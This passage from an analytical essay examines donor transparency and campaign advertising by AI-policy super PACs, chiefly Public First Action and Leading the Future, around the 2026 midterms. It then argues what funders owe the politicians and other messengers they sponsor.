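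Anthropic made both gifts on the condition that Public First Action not use them to influence the election of any candidate. By early November, the nonprofit had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, as Koltai (2026) reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. If the group has kept to that condition, none of this $24.3 million came from Anthropic. The nonprofit has no other publicly known donor, so Transformer's earlier minimum of $5.5 million in anonymous election money is now far too low. The condition does less to keep Anthropic out of elections than it seems to, though, because a gift for education frees other donors' money for campaigning.

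Direct donors to the super PACs are on record. Citation Needed's list includes $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and almost $2.2 million from five of his colleagues.

Transformer begins its case for more openness with Public First Action's own priorities. The group puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its policy list and wants AI companies to reveal more, while hiding the names of most of the people who pay for its campaigning. Transformer accepts that a secret donation is far less dangerous than a secret flaw in an AI system. But in both cases the public needs the information to check what powerful organisations are doing.

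The group declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to one of the super PACs under his own name, came closest to defending the structure when he said it "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to do better than their industry's standard.

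A better defence would be that donors could suffer for giving openly. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Employees who secretly support Public First Action might fear the same from their colleagues. But Brockman's colleagues could object only because they knew about the money, and disclosure is meant to let people hold donors to account. Some safety donors are also willing to explain themselves. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gives to both parties because he doesn't want industry money to frighten politicians into silence.

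Leading the Future is more open about its donors because, as a super PAC, it has to name them. Koltai attributes its network's $125 million to the Brockmans, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. But its disclosure has gaps too. The news site NOTUS reported that the $125 million it announced for 2025 included money raised by affiliated nonprofits. Transformer found that Perplexity, a government contractor that isn't allowed to spend on elections, had given $100,000 through a separate company.

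| | Public First Action and its super PACs | Leading the Future and its affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation and one national rulebook |
| Money raised | More than $80 million by 30 June, plus $20 million from Anthropic in July | $125 million |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders |
| Role of the nonprofit | Gave $24.3 million to super PACs | Build American AI runs advocacy campaigns and doesn't name all its donors |
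| Competitive races in November | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost | Lost all three |

Leading the Future named its donors, but that didn't make it popular. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's money and OpenAI executives' money as parts of one effort to buy influence, and calls for stronger disclosure rules. This criticism is harder for Public First Action to answer than the one about effective altruism, because its largest known donor, Anthropic, sells AI. Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic's policies would benefit its own business. Stewart and Carson could respond by supporting a rule that Anthropic opposes.

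Their advertisements are harder to defend than their choice of donors. In Texas, Defending Our Values promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy promoted the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that the network's advertisements seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience, and that the ones for De La Cruz and Allred didn't mention AI. Leading the Future did the same for its own candidates. A bipartisan group can honestly support people who disagree about Trump, but a Republican who sees the name "Defending Our Values" has no reason to suspect that the same donors are paying for the opposite message elsewhere. That Republican would probably think differently of the advertisement if they knew. Public First Action passes the publicity test on its leaders, its purpose and Anthropic's gifts, but fails it on these advertisements and on its other donors.

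The midterm results don't show whether open support hurt the messengers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First's network spent about $15 million on Alex Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores is a Democrat who co-wrote a state AI law, not an unexpected messenger, so the network's largest expenditure had little to do with finding one.

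In November the network's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener in California, and most of its Republicans lost, including De La Cruz. Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans did not succeed this year. That is true if success means winning seats, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and many Republicans lost without any help from AI donors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also say in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. An advertisement that leaves out AI also can't show whether a Republican can persuade other Republicans about it.

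### What funders owe the messenger

A sponsored pastor risks losing the trust of a congregation that would be hard to replace, while the funder can look for another pastor. Funders should therefore make sure that messengers know, before agreeing, who the original donors are and not just which nonprofit signs the cheque, what else those donors support, what they hope to gain, and what opponents are likely to say. An evangelical leader deserved to hear about the Hewlett Foundation's grants to Planned Parenthood before signing a climate statement that Hewlett helped to promote. The child-safety groups that left OpenAI's coalition had endorsed its proposals before learning a fact that changed their decision.

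If Kremer really hadn't heard of effective altruism when she joined Humans First, her recruiters hadn't prepared her for the accusation her critics would make most often. She might well have taken the job anyway, but she should have had the chance to consider the accusation first.

Messengers also need a chance to reconsider their consent when circumstances change. A colonel who accepted money from a research charity in January may feel differently if an AI company becomes the charity's main donor in July. Candidates have even less say, because super PACs are supposed to spend independently of them. De La Cruz could not approve or refuse the advertisements that supported him. A super PAC should at least name everyone who paid, so that such a candidate can publicly reject the support.

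Now that Trump's allies are attacking effective altruism, a Republican who takes money from safety advocates may lose friends, clients or a primary. The funder can't prevent this but can help. For example, it could promise a year's pay if the messenger loses work over the connection, answer reporters' questions about the grant, and let the messenger leave without a public quarrel.

When a funder opposes a messenger's other aims, it is harder to say whether the funder wrongs the messenger. Political allies disagree about most things, and a secular donor who pays a pastor to speak about AI isn't exploiting the pastor if both know where they differ. The donor does exploit the pastor if the donor relies on the pastor's ignorance or plans to use the influence gained against the pastor's church. A fair test is whether the pastor would still accept the money after reading the donor's full list of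 grants.

Funders also have to consider the people affected by a messenger's other aims. A reader commenting on Transformer's article accused Public First Action of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. If that is accurate, the donors helped those politicians pursue all their other aims and got little on AI in return. A donor who thinks a senator's immigration policy is cruel can't disregard it just because the money was meant for AI. Narrower support avoids much of the problem, because a grant for a lecture on AI pays for one lecture, while money that gets a senator re-elected contributes to every vote the senator casts for six years.
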